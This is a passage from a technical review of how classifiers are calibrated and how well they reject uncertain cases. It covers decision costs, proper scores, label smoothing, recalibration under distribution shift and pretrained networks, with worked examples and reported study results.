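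4. Train the second model on the target (1 − s̃)y + s̃/K, using mostly clean copies at first and mostly noisy ones later.

Label smoothing sets the target, with a different strength for each copy. With ten classes and half the pixels noise, the target for the correct class is 0.69 if the classifier still gives that class a probability of 0.8, and 0.55 if it gives only 0.1. The target is the full label when there is no noise and close to uniform when every pixel is noise.

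The second model outputs a positive number for each class, representing the evidence for that class. Dividing each number by the total gives the probabilities, and the total shows how much evidence there is. With three classes, outputs of 2, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as 20, 20 and 20 but represent a tenth of the evidence. In principle, this separates an unfamiliar image from an ambiguous one, which a single confidence score cannot do.

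Barker and colleagues tested how well GUIDE separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives percentages for the original classifier and GUIDE, averaged over ten trials. Each method has its own threshold for accepting images.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | AUROC | Familiar accepted | Unfamiliar accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits / clothing | 84.2 → 94.9 | 79.3 → 87.1 | 24.9 → 7.3 |
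| MNIST digits / Japanese characters | 88.3 → 96.7 | 80.7 → 89.8 | 18.2 → 6.8 |
| MNIST digits / handwritten letters | 85.5 → 91.1 | 81.6 → 84.9 | 24.1 → 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 82.0 → 89.4 | 64.5 → 80.7 | 12.0 → 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 70.4 → 71.6 | 51.9 → 56.7 | 21.0 → 24.0 |
| Flowers / weeds | 66.8 → 81.6 | 45.1 → 75.0 | 19.0 → 19.5 |

GUIDE improved the AUROC for every pair. But on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it accepted more house numbers than the original classifier because its threshold let in more images from both datasets. A user who mainly wants to keep unfamiliar images out would need a stricter threshold.

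The softened targets mattered more than the noise. Barker and colleagues also took EMM, an earlier method that trains a second model in a similar way, and gave it GUIDE's noisy images without the softened targets or GUIDE's loss function. Its AUROC fell for all six dataset pairs, including from 78.8% to 56.0% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is little better than chance. Without softened targets, the model is trained to give confident answers to heavily corrupted images, the opposite of what GUIDE is meant to teach.

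The gain nearly vanished when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. Training on black and white specks is a poor substitute for training on photographs of unfamiliar animals. GUIDE also assigns the full label to every clean image, even a confusing one that the original classifier gets wrong. The noise therefore gives the second model no direct training in recognising errors on clean images. In the SVHN comparison, the second model's listed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.5%, against 93.3% for the original classifier, so a user may do better to keep the original classifier's answers and use GUIDE only to decide which images to reject.

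## Whether better calibration leads to better decisions

When a system rejects a case, a person has to handle it, which takes time and money. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose that for models A, B and C from the background section, a wrong action has a loss of 10, rejecting a case has a loss of 1, and a right action has no loss.

If the model's answer is right with probability p, acting on it costs 10(1 − p) on average. This is less than the cost of a referral when p is above 0.9. In general, if a wrong action costs L and a referral costs r, the system should act when

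p > 1 − r/L

Model A gives a confidence of 0.80 on every case, so the system refers every case, at a cost of 1.00 each. Model B gives 0.98 on three quarters of the cases. The system acts on those at an average cost of 0.20 and refers the rest, so the cost per case is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.40. A and B both have zero ECE, even though B has the lower cost. Model C gives 0.95 on every case, so the system acts on every case. One answer in five is wrong, which makes the cost 2.00 per case.

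Recalibrating C turns it into A and halves its cost, but no recalibration can lower that cost to B's 0.40. How much recalibration or better ranking helps depends on the costs, and in this table a referral always costs 1.

| Cost of a wrong action | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

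If a wrong action costs twice as much as a referral, C's overconfidence does no harm, because 0.80 and 0.95 are both above the threshold for acting. If a wrong action costs 100 times as much, even B's 0.98 is too low to act on. B is cheaper than A when a wrong action costs between 1.35 and 50 times as much as a referral. Recalibrating C saves money only when a wrong action costs between 5 and 20 times as much as a referral.

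Calibration guarantees that people who see only a model's predictions can do no better than treat them as the true probabilities, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves this for decisions in general. But the guarantee compares different ways of using the same predictions, not the predictions of different models. Referring everything is the best use of a constant 0.80, yet using B still costs less.

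*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) uses the guarantee to define a measure of miscalibration, which is the payoff people lose by trusting the predictions without correcting them. When a mistake costs 10, C's loss is 2.00 − 1.00 = 1.00. The loss is zero for A and B whatever the costs, so this measure cannot distinguish between them either.

### Splitting a proper score

The Brier score does separate A from B, and splitting it into two parts shows why. Take all the cases with confidence s, and let c be the share of them that are right. The average squared difference between s and the outcome is

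c(1 − s)² + (1 − c)s² = (s − c)² + c(1 − c)

The term (s − c)² is the miscalibration part of the three-part split in the background section. Perfect recalibration removes it and leaves c(1 − c), which combines the other two parts. This remainder averages 0.16 for A and C but 0.0628 for B.

If a model's overall accuracy is a, and c is its accuracy at a given confidence level, its average remainder equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of c. Among models with the same overall accuracy, the remainder is therefore lower only if accuracy differs more between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, which means that confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The miscalibration term does not measure this separation.

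The Brier score can also be read as a cost. Let a wrong action cost 1 and a referral cost β, with every β between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a case with confidence q and a true chance p of being right, the system refers when β is below 1 − q. Its average cost over all values of β is

(1 − q)²/2 + (1 − p)q

which works out as half the expected Brier score plus half the chance of an error. The averages are 0.191 for C, 0.180 for A and 0.131 for B. Recalibrating C saves 0.011, and telling the cases apart saves another 0.049.

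On the same scale, the example with costs of 10 and 1 has β = 0.1, where recalibration saves 0.10 and telling cases apart saves 0.06. So recalibration can save more for a particular decision, even though it saves less on average across all decisions.

### Cases that share a confidence

Part of the remainder is grouping loss, which arises when cases with the same confidence have different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a cancer test that assigns a risk of 60% to a group of patients. Because the test is calibrated, 60% of them have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. A doctor who treats everyone with an assigned risk above 50% would treat both subgroups, including the one where only 20% have cancer.

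For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence. If the two subgroups are equally large, each has a true probability 0.4 away from the average of 0.6, so the grouping loss is 0.16. The expected Brier score that remains after calibration is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other 0.08 comes from randomness that no model could remove using the same inputs.

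Nobody knows the true probabilities of real cases, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a minimum for the grouping loss. They use a decision tree to split cases with similar confidence according to the activations in the network's last hidden layer, then compare the groups' accuracies on separate data. If cases with a confidence of 0.7 split into two equal groups with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. They also correct for small groups and for the spread of confidences within a bin, both of which would inflate the estimate.

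They applied this to 15 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys or tattoos, most networks had substantial grouping loss. This loss remained after isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. After recalibration, ConvNeXt-Tiny's confidence matched its accuracy on average, but the network was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. A large vision transformer with slightly better accuracy had less grouping loss.

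They found little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A text classifier showed the same contrast between topics it had trained on and new ones. The method gives only a minimum, so a low estimate does not prove that the confidences are right for individual cases. A finer split might reveal differences the tree missed.

### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot compare real models with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. If overall accuracy is a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. The selective-classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. At 75% coverage, the gap is 0.02 for Model B and 0.20 for Model A. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it is 0.023 for B and 0.179 for A.

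They attribute the gap to five sources:

- inputs that are truly ambiguous;
- a model too limited to match the best possible classifier;
- confidence that puts the cases in the wrong order;
- chance variation in a finite test set;
- imperfect optimisation and distribution shift.

The sum of these terms is an upper limit on the gap, and it can count the same errors twice. Suppose the inputs show only which of B's two groups a case belongs to. Then, for Model A at 75% coverage, the ambiguity term is 0.20 and the ranking term is 0.18. They add up to 0.38, but the gap is only 0.20. The list is therefore more useful for finding possible causes of the gap than for measuring how much each one contributes.

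In their CIFAR-100 experiment, mentioned in the background section, temperature scaling had little effect on the gap. The table gives the full results, which also appear in Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Each entry is the average gap, followed by the ECE.

| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax confidence | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
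| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling reduced the small network's ECE by 94% but its gap by only about 1%. Self-adaptive training gave that network a slightly smaller gap than temperature scaling did, but a much higher ECE. Ensembles reduced the gap most, by 16% to 24%.

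Self-adaptive training itself softens labels. Halfway through training, the targets start to move from the original labels towards the network's predictions. With the setting used here, a target of 1 becomes 0.94 after one update if the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.4. Unlike label smoothing, the method softens labels most where the network disagrees with them. It also adds a class that the network can use to abstain.

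The larger networks and the ensembles may have smaller gaps in the table partly because they make fewer errors. If the order is random, the average gap is −a log a, where a is the model's accuracy. That is 0.05 for a model with 95% accuracy and 0.18 for one with 80%.

In another experiment, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its internal features, to test whether those features held information about errors that the ResNet's confidence did not reflect. On CIFAR-10, this predictor gained little over the ResNet's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, it clearly outperformed the ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence, but gained little over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a set of car photographs, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other methods. The ordinary networks thus already contained useful information about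 their errors that rescaling the output could not recover.

Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy, so the system can no longer rank the cases within that bin. The thesis had recommended a form of binning for selective classification, but the published paper advises against it. The paper also advises against methods that rescale each class separately, because Le-Coz and colleagues found in 2024 that these methods lowered the AUROC.

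The gap grew when the data changed. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and added noise, and on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The networks fell further below the ideal curve for their accuracy as the corruption got stronger. Lower accuracy again explains some of this, but a user who relied on rejection to filter out errors would be worse off whatever the cause.

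### Human disagreement and soft labels

No method of ranking predictions can remove the errors that come from real ambiguity. Rabanser and Papernot found lower accuracy at a given coverage on images whose labels people disagreed about. They also tested Gemma 3-IT 4B, a small language model, on exam questions grouped by how much people and language models agreed. Its average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Hard questions also cause disagreement, so this split does not isolate ambiguity.

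Soft labels are meant to prepare a network for ambiguous cases, but uniform smoothing softens every label equally. Suppose everyone calls one image a ship, while 60% of people call another a cat and 40% call it a dog. With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives both images a target of 0.91 for the majority class and 0.01 for each of the others. The squared distance from the human answers is 0.009 for the ship and 0.249 for the other image. Ordinary labels, which put all the probability on the majority class, have distances of 0 and 0.32. Smoothing therefore makes the clear label slightly worse and leaves most of the error in the ambiguous one. Mixup's labels also don't depend on how clear the original images were.

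In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured how far ordinary calibration falls short of human judgements. The study used two datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI takes sentence pairs from the older SNLI and MNLI collections and has 100 human judgements per pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

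Dogah trained three image networks and three language networks on ordinary labels, then fitted one temperature for each network on validation data with a single label per case and another on half of the human distributions. The remaining half served as the test set. The human-fitted temperature improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 for the image networks, but by much more for the language networks. The table gives the Brier score against the human distributions and the ECE against the majority label, each with the single-label temperature first and the human-fitted one second.

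| Network and source of the pairs | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.184 → 0.140 | 0.091 → 0.130 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 0.206 → 0.156 | 0.108 → 0.099 |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 0.318 → 0.265 | 0.155 → 0.060 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 0.302 → 0.169 | 0.241 → 0.041 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 0.284 → 0.165 | 0.204 → 0.054 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 0.232 → 0.158 | 0.149 → 0.054 |

The human-fitted temperatures were higher in all nine tests, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for language. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern. Dogah concludes that engineers who calibrate with majority labels lower a model's confidence too little where people disagree.

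That is probably right, but the language comparison exaggerates the effect. The human-fitted temperature came from ChaosNLI itself, a collection chosen for its ambiguity, while the ordinary one came from separate validation data. In five of the six language tests, the human-fitted temperature also improved the ECE against majority labels. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from fitting the temperature on similarly ambiguous sentences, regardless of which labels are used. Fitting a third temperature to ChaosNLI's majority labels would separate the effect of the sentences from that of the labels. The MNLI results are also hard to interpret because the networks were right on only 50% to 53% of the pairs.

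Even with the better temperature, more than half of the original Brier score remains in each language test. This version of the score would be zero if the network matched every human distribution exactly. A single temperature cannot make the network identify which sentences people disagree about.

Training on the distribution of human labels for each example could teach a network to tell clear cases from ambiguous ones, because people disagree more about the ambiguous ones. Peterson and colleagues, who collected the CIFAR-10H labels, reported in 2019 that training on them made image classifiers more robust. But collecting dozens of judgements per example is expensive. Human disagreement also reflects only the ambiguity of an example, not gaps in what the network has learned. For example, a photograph of an unusual animal may be clear to every annotator but unfamiliar to the network.

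### When the level of the probability matters

A model that ranks cases well can still lead to poor decisions if the decision rule is fixed. Suppose an engineer trains Model B with label smoothing at α = 0.2 and the model learns the smoothed targets perfectly. With four classes, its confidences of 0.98 and 0.26 become 0.834 and 0.258. The order of the cases is unchanged, but none reaches the threshold of 0.9, so the system refers every case and the cost is 1.00, the same as with Model A. Recalibration, or a lower threshold chosen on labelled data, would bring the cost back to 0.40. Recalibration also lets users with different costs use the same probabilities.

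Some decisions depend on the risk of an outcome even when that outcome is unlikely. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but knowing the risk could change the patient's care. A selective classifier that answers only clear cases would be little help to a radiologist here.

They therefore train a second model to reject cases where the confidence itself is unreliable. They train it on artificially altered data, on which the first model's confidence is sometimes badly wrong. Such a system could accept B's hard cases, because 0.26 is the correct probability for them. Compared with rejecting the least confident cases, the method lowered calibration error among accepted cases by 18% to 25%, averaged over levels of coverage.

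Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy can also expose deliberate abuse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes how a dishonest lender could train its model to be unsure about a group of applicants it does not want to serve. The attack, called Mirage, makes the model assign nearly equal probabilities to the possible answers for that group, with the correct answer slightly ahead. Accuracy stays high, but the lender can use the model's uncertainty to justify putting the group through a long review. An auditor can detect this because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The auditor needs test cases from the affected group, since the effect on a small group could disappear in an overall average.

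The form of calibration a model needs depends on the decision. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls a model decision-calibrated for a set of decisions if the loss that users calculate from its predictions equals the loss they actually incur. Model C fails this test because its users expect a loss of 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 per case but incur 2.00.

They prove that calibrating the top answer's confidence is exactly what users need when they can only answer or abstain and all wrong answers are equally bad, as in the example with A, B and C. It is not enough when some mistakes are worse than others. A skin scanner might give two patients a 0.6 probability of a harmless mole. If the other 0.4 is melanoma for one patient and another harmless condition for the other, the patients need different care, but calibrating the top answer's confidence does not ensure that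 the 0.4 is divided correctly.

Calibrating every combination of class probabilities would solve this, but the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues instead limit the number of actions a user can choose from. Their algorithm sorts the predictions into one group per action, searching for the grouping where the average prediction and the average outcome within each group differ most. It shifts each group's predictions by that group's difference, then repeats the search until no large difference is left. A model that always predicts the average outcome would also pass this test, so the algorithm is designed to keep the squared error from rising. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the idea to risk-averse people.

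Zhao and colleagues tested recalibration on a network that classified photographs of seven kinds of skin condition. A hypothetical hospital using the original network would have expected much lower losses than it actually incurred. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses nearly matched. The researchers also generated 500 random sets of losses for decisions with three possible actions. Applied to a temperature-scaled network, their method brought expected losses closer to actual ones but reduced the actual losses only slightly.

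## What happens to calibration when the data change

When the data change, a network usually makes more errors, and its confidence tends to fall by less than its accuracy. A method that lowers all confidence can therefore look well calibrated under distribution shift without detecting the shift. Suppose two networks, one trained with ordinary labels and the other with label smoothing, give identical answers, and their accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.75.

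| | Before the shift | After the shift | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both networks | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Confidence, ordinary labels | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Confidence, smoothed labels | 0.88 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, ordinary | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, smoothed | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.15 |

The smoothed network is worse calibrated than the ordinary one before the shift and better calibrated after it. But average confidence falls by only 0.05 in both networks while accuracy falls by 0.20, so neither network's confidence tracks the shift better. Subtracting 0.09 from every confidence of the ordinary network would produce the smoothed network's average confidence both before and after the shift.

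Lowering all confidences by an amount d brings average confidence closer to accuracy whenever a network is overconfident by more than d/2, which is 0.045 here. A large enough shift in the data makes most networks more overconfident than that, so a comparison on shifted data alone tends to favour the method with the lowest confidence.

A published gain may be of this kind if the method is worse calibrated on familiar data, or if the gain disappears after both networks are recalibrated in the same way. The gain would be more convincing if the drop in confidence matched the drop in accuracy more closely, or if confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones on the shifted data.

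### Corrupted images

Ferianc and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training noise. For image classification, they tested 12 kinds of noise on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They first tuned the learning rate and weight decay without noise. Then, for each kind of noise, they ran 50 trials, kept the settings with the lowest cross-entropy on validation images, and retrained with them three times. They tested the networks on the original test images and on copies with 19 types of corruption, such as snow, fog and blur, each at five strengths.

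Almost every kind of noise reduced the error on the original images. Label smoothing and mixup reduced it without generally improving calibration. On the corrupted images, however, mixup had the best calibration overall because of its gains on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, its ECE was slightly higher than without noise. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results as percentages, first for the original images and then for the corrupted ones.

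| Training | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 12.0 → 32.3 | 4.0 → 16.4 |
| Label smoothing | 11.9 → 31.6 | 5.1 → 9.5 |
| Mixup | 11.0 → 28.4 | 5.4 → 7.3 |
| AugMix | 7.5 → 18.8 | 1.2 → 6.3 |

Label smoothing closely matches the invented example. It hardly changed the number of errors, worsened calibration on the original images and greatly improved it on the corrupted ones. Mixup showed a similar pattern, though its ECE on the original images varied widely between the three runs. AugMix improved calibration on both sets, but it also removed about two fifths of the errors on corrupted images, which by itself reduces overconfidence.

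Ferianc and colleagues also checked whether methods that did well on the original images did well on the corrupted ones. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of methods that keep their order minus the share that swap places. It averaged 0.86 for error but only 0.50 for ECE. Ignoring ties, 93% of pairs kept their order for error and 75% for ECE, compared with 50% expected by chance. Tau for ECE ranged from 1.00 on SVHN to 0.12 on TinyImageNet, where the methods' calibration ranking on the original images barely predicted their ranking on the corrupted ones.

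AugMix trains on distorted images, so it might do well only because the test corruptions resemble its own distortions. To check this, Ferianc and colleagues tested the TinyImageNet networks on black-and-white sketches of the same 200 classes. The table gives results for original images, corrupted images and sketches, in that order, in per cent.

| Training | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 54.2 → 75.7 → 89.6 | 16.4 → 10.1 → 8.7 |
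| Label smoothing | 52.5 → 74.0 → 88.2 | 29.5 → 16.6 → 5.3 |
| Mixup | 54.0 → 75.3 → 89.3 | 16.3 → 10.3 → 7.3 |
| Dropout | 43.3 → 69.3 → 87.6 | 10.3 → 20.1 → 34.7 |
| AugMix | 42.5 → 61.6 → 83.1 | 4.9 → 15.8 → 20.1 |

On the sketches, AugMix was still more accurate than training without noise, so its distortions do more than prepare the network for the corruptions. But it was better calibrated only on the original images, where its ECE was much lower. On both the corrupted images and the sketches, its ECE was higher.

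Label smoothing had the worst ECE of all 17 configurations on the original images and the best on the sketches. Ferianc and colleagues do not report whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident, but the smoothed network was most likely badly underconfident on the original images. Its accuracy fell from 48% to 12% on the sketches, which would have brought accuracy closer to the network's low confidence and improved its ECE, even though it was wrong on 88% of the sketches.

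AugMix and label smoothing have a similar ECE on the corrupted TinyImageNet images, but their cross-entropies are 3.14 and 4.15, compared with 3.90 for training without noise. Measured by cross-entropy, AugMix gives clearly better probabilities than training without noise, and label smoothing gives worse ones.

### Natural shifts

Digital fog and blur are easy to produce but may not resemble the changes that networks encounter in use, so Roschewitz and colleagues studied eight tasks with natural shifts. Besides the changes of scanner, patient population and camera location mentioned in the background section, they tested networks on tissue samples stained at other hospitals, new subtypes of familiar animals and objects, and paintings and drawings of things the networks had learned to classify from photographs.

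The study covered 420 networks. 240 started from random weights, with six network designs and five training methods for each task, and the other 180 started from large pretrained models. The training methods were ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with high probability.

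Entropy regularisation leaves the labels alone and rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. For a training example with label y, it minimises

−log q_y − βH(q), where H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

The entropy H ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes are equally likely, so the reward is at most β log K. Label smoothing penalizes near-certainty more strongly, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero.

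Roschewitz and colleagues set β to 0.1 and the smoothing share to 0.05 for every task. They chose these values based on how well calibrated the networks were on unshifted data, since an engineer cannot tune a network on changes that have not happened yet.

In a calculation with ten classes and a training image that the network can fit perfectly, the loss at these strengths is lowest at a confidence of 0.9996 with entropy regularisation, 0.955 with label smoothing and 0.921 with both. The entropy term has almost no effect by itself here because the loss from the label outweighs it. With label smoothing, the loss from the label is no longer lowest at full certainty, and the same entropy term lowers confidence by a further 0.034.

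Training with both methods gave the best results on shifted data when the networks were not recalibrated afterwards. Among networks that started from random weights, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two tasks with new subtypes of animals and objects, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method alone was as consistent. Accuracy was similar for all five training methods, so fewer errors do not explain the combination's advantage.

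The improvement often came with worse calibration on unshifted images. For networks that started from pretrained models, the combination had the lowest raw ECE under shift on six tasks, but it worsened calibration on unshifted images in three of them. In ensembles, it raised the ECE on unshifted images in five of the eight tasks.

Recalibration removed the advantage under shift too. After Roschewitz and colleagues applied temperature scaling or a similar method, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, and for nearly all the calibrators they found no significant difference between training methods. One would expect this if smoothing and entropy regularisation mainly lower confidence by an amount that later recalibration undoes. They conclude that anyone who recalibrates a network needs neither. They did not measure how well confidence ranks errors, so the training methods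 may still differ there.

### Recalibrating with unrelated images

The most effective recalibration for single networks in the study used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of surfaces and patterns from the Textures dataset to the usual labelled images, about one for every ten. They gave each photograph a target probability of 1/K for each of the K classes, then fitted the temperature to the mixture.

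A texture belongs to none of the classes, so any confidence above 1/K increases the loss, and raising the temperature reduces it. Suppose a ten-class network is right on 95% of 1,000 ordinary images, and it gives all of them and 100 textures the same confidence, with the rest of the probability spread evenly. The average target for its answers is then

(1,000 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.1) / 1,100 = 0.87

Temperature scaling would set the confidence to 0.95 without the textures, but with them it sets it to 0.87. This is 0.08 too low for familiar images, though closer to the actual accuracy if a shift reduces accuracy enough.

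Adding textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, whatever the training method. It made little difference whether the task's images resembled the textures, as animal photographs do, or looked unlike them, as mammograms do. Since the textures can hardly contain information about a new mammography scanner, they most likely help by lowering confidence. Lower confidence would also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrators that used textures sometimes had a much higher error on unshifted images.

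More elaborate calibrators added little. Energy-based calibration computes a separate temperature for each image from the overall size of its logits and is designed to work with unrelated images. Plain temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same images. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature based on how far an image's internal features are from familiar ones, so it could in principle respond to the shift itself. It helped substantially on mammograms, worsened calibration on the tissue images when combined with some calibrators, and had little effect on many of the other tasks.

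The advice was reversed for ensembles, because adding textures often made their calibration worse on both familiar and shifted data. As with mixup, averaging the members had already lowered confidence. Scaling each member before averaging gave lower errors under shift, while scaling the finished ensemble gave lower errors on familiar data in most tasks. This fits the same explanation, because an average of calibrated members is underconfident on familiar images, so accuracy can fall further before the ensemble becomes overconfident.

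All these methods have to guess how far accuracy will fall. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, makes this exact for a simple network that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Suppose the network has two classes and good calibration on its original graph. If t is the size of the logit and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), then on a new graph

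confidence = σ(t), accuracy = σ(κt)

The number κ depends on how often linked nodes belong to the same class and how noisy their features are. If κ is 0.5, answers with t = 2 have a confidence of 0.88 but are right only 73% of the time. A single temperature of 1/κ, here 2, corrects every confidence.

Finding κ requires knowing the accuracy on the new graph. On five real graphs, a single temperature restored calibration when Bahi chose it using the true labels. Estimating the accuracy without labels halved the error on simulated graphs but was unreliable on the real ones. An engineer who sets a smoothing share or adds textures before deployment has even less information, so the chosen strength suits only some sizes of shift.

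### Pretrained networks

In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, starting from a pretrained model improved calibration under shift more than any choice of training loss. They compared a vision transformer trained from random weights with one of the same size that started from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large collection of images. The pretrained one was better calibrated, so the advantage came from pretraining, not size. Pretrained networks were also more accurate on shifted data, and unlike smoothing, pretraining still helped after recalibration.

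Hekler and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, the newer pretrained networks that were underconfident on ImageNet, on increasingly corrupted images. The networks' accuracy and expected calibration error both fell as the corruption grew stronger. Three older networks started out better calibrated but grew more overconfident under the same corruptions.

On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, the ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. If these changes mainly reflect the average gap between confidence and accuracy, both groups moved towards overconfidence by similar amounts, and the ECE changed in opposite directions because the newer networks started underconfident and the older ones overconfident.

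The newer networks also did much better on ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs. Their ECE stayed about the same, while the older networks' ECE rose sharply. This looks more like a real difference in how confidence responds to a change in the data. However, the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, and one of the three older networks was a ResNet-50.

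Recalibrating an underconfident network can worsen its calibration after the data shift. In the invented example, adding 0.07 to the smoothed network's confidence makes it perfectly calibrated on familiar data, but after the shift its confidence is off by 0.15 instead of 0.08. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, whose ECE at the two highest levels of corruption was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Recalibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but raised its ECE on ImageNet-A.

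When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks to recognise skin conditions, the favourable pattern disappeared, and calibration got worse as corruption increased in both newer and older designs. They therefore attribute the pattern to training on ImageNet and similar images, not to the network designs. The training recipes combine extensive pretraining with regularisation and augmentation, and the study could not separate their effects. Label smoothing and mixup may explain some of the underconfidence, but these experiments do not show how much.

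In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied networks for satellite images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which turn an image into a list of features, and kept the encoders' weights fixed. On clear images, encoders pretrained on satellite data had an average ECE of 0.034, and those pretrained on ordinary photographs averaged 0.038. A baseline with random filters was less accurate but had almost the same ECE, 0.039.

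At a medium level of simulated cloud, the networks' average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and almost every network became strongly overconfident. Kendall's tau between the ECE rankings on clear and cloudy images was 0.07, so a network's rank on clear images barely predicted its rank on cloudy ones. Confidence also became less useful for finding errors, as rejecting the least confident tenth of cases raised accuracy less and less.

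Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not improve calibration at this level of cloud. For the encoders pretrained on satellite data, the ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ovadia and colleagues had found in 2019 that temperature scaling often fails under moderate shift. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

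Lehmann and colleagues did not vary training noise, but their results suggest two ways it might matter. The features of encoders pretrained on satellite data changed less when the image was corrupted, and these encoders tended to make more confident errors. If the features hardly change, the confidence of the classifier on top is unlikely to fall much. Augmentation that trains a network to ignore distortions could have the same side effect. On the other hand, pretraining on photographs often includes blur and colour changes, which Lehmann and colleagues suggest may explain why those encoders were less overconfident. One encoder, Panopticon, had stable features and still made the fewest confident errors, so stability alone does not cause the problem. Settling the question would require pretraining the same encoder with and without blur and colour augmentation.

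### Preserving early uncertainty

Label smoothing and a single temperature treat every image alike. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026) introduced a method that instead tries to preserve the differences in confidence that a network shows between examples early in training. In the paper, networks gave some training examples low confidence early on, but further training raised nearly all of them towards certainty.

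The method has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way and save a copy from an early point, chosen by its calibration and accuracy on validation data. For CIFAR-10 this is after 60 of 200 passes.
2. For each class, average the saved copy's features over that class's training examples, giving more weight to those it classifies confidently. Turn each example's similarity to these class averages into a second set of probabilities.
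3. Train the network on the ordinary labels with two penalties, one for departing from the early predictions and one for departing from the probabilities based on similarity.

The first penalty works like label smoothing with a separate strength for each example. If the early copy gives the labelled class a probability p and the penalty has weight α, the sum of the two terms is lowest at a confidence of (1 + αp)/(1 + α). With α = 0.2, that confidence is 0.99 for an example with p = 0.95 and 0.90 for one with p = 0.40.

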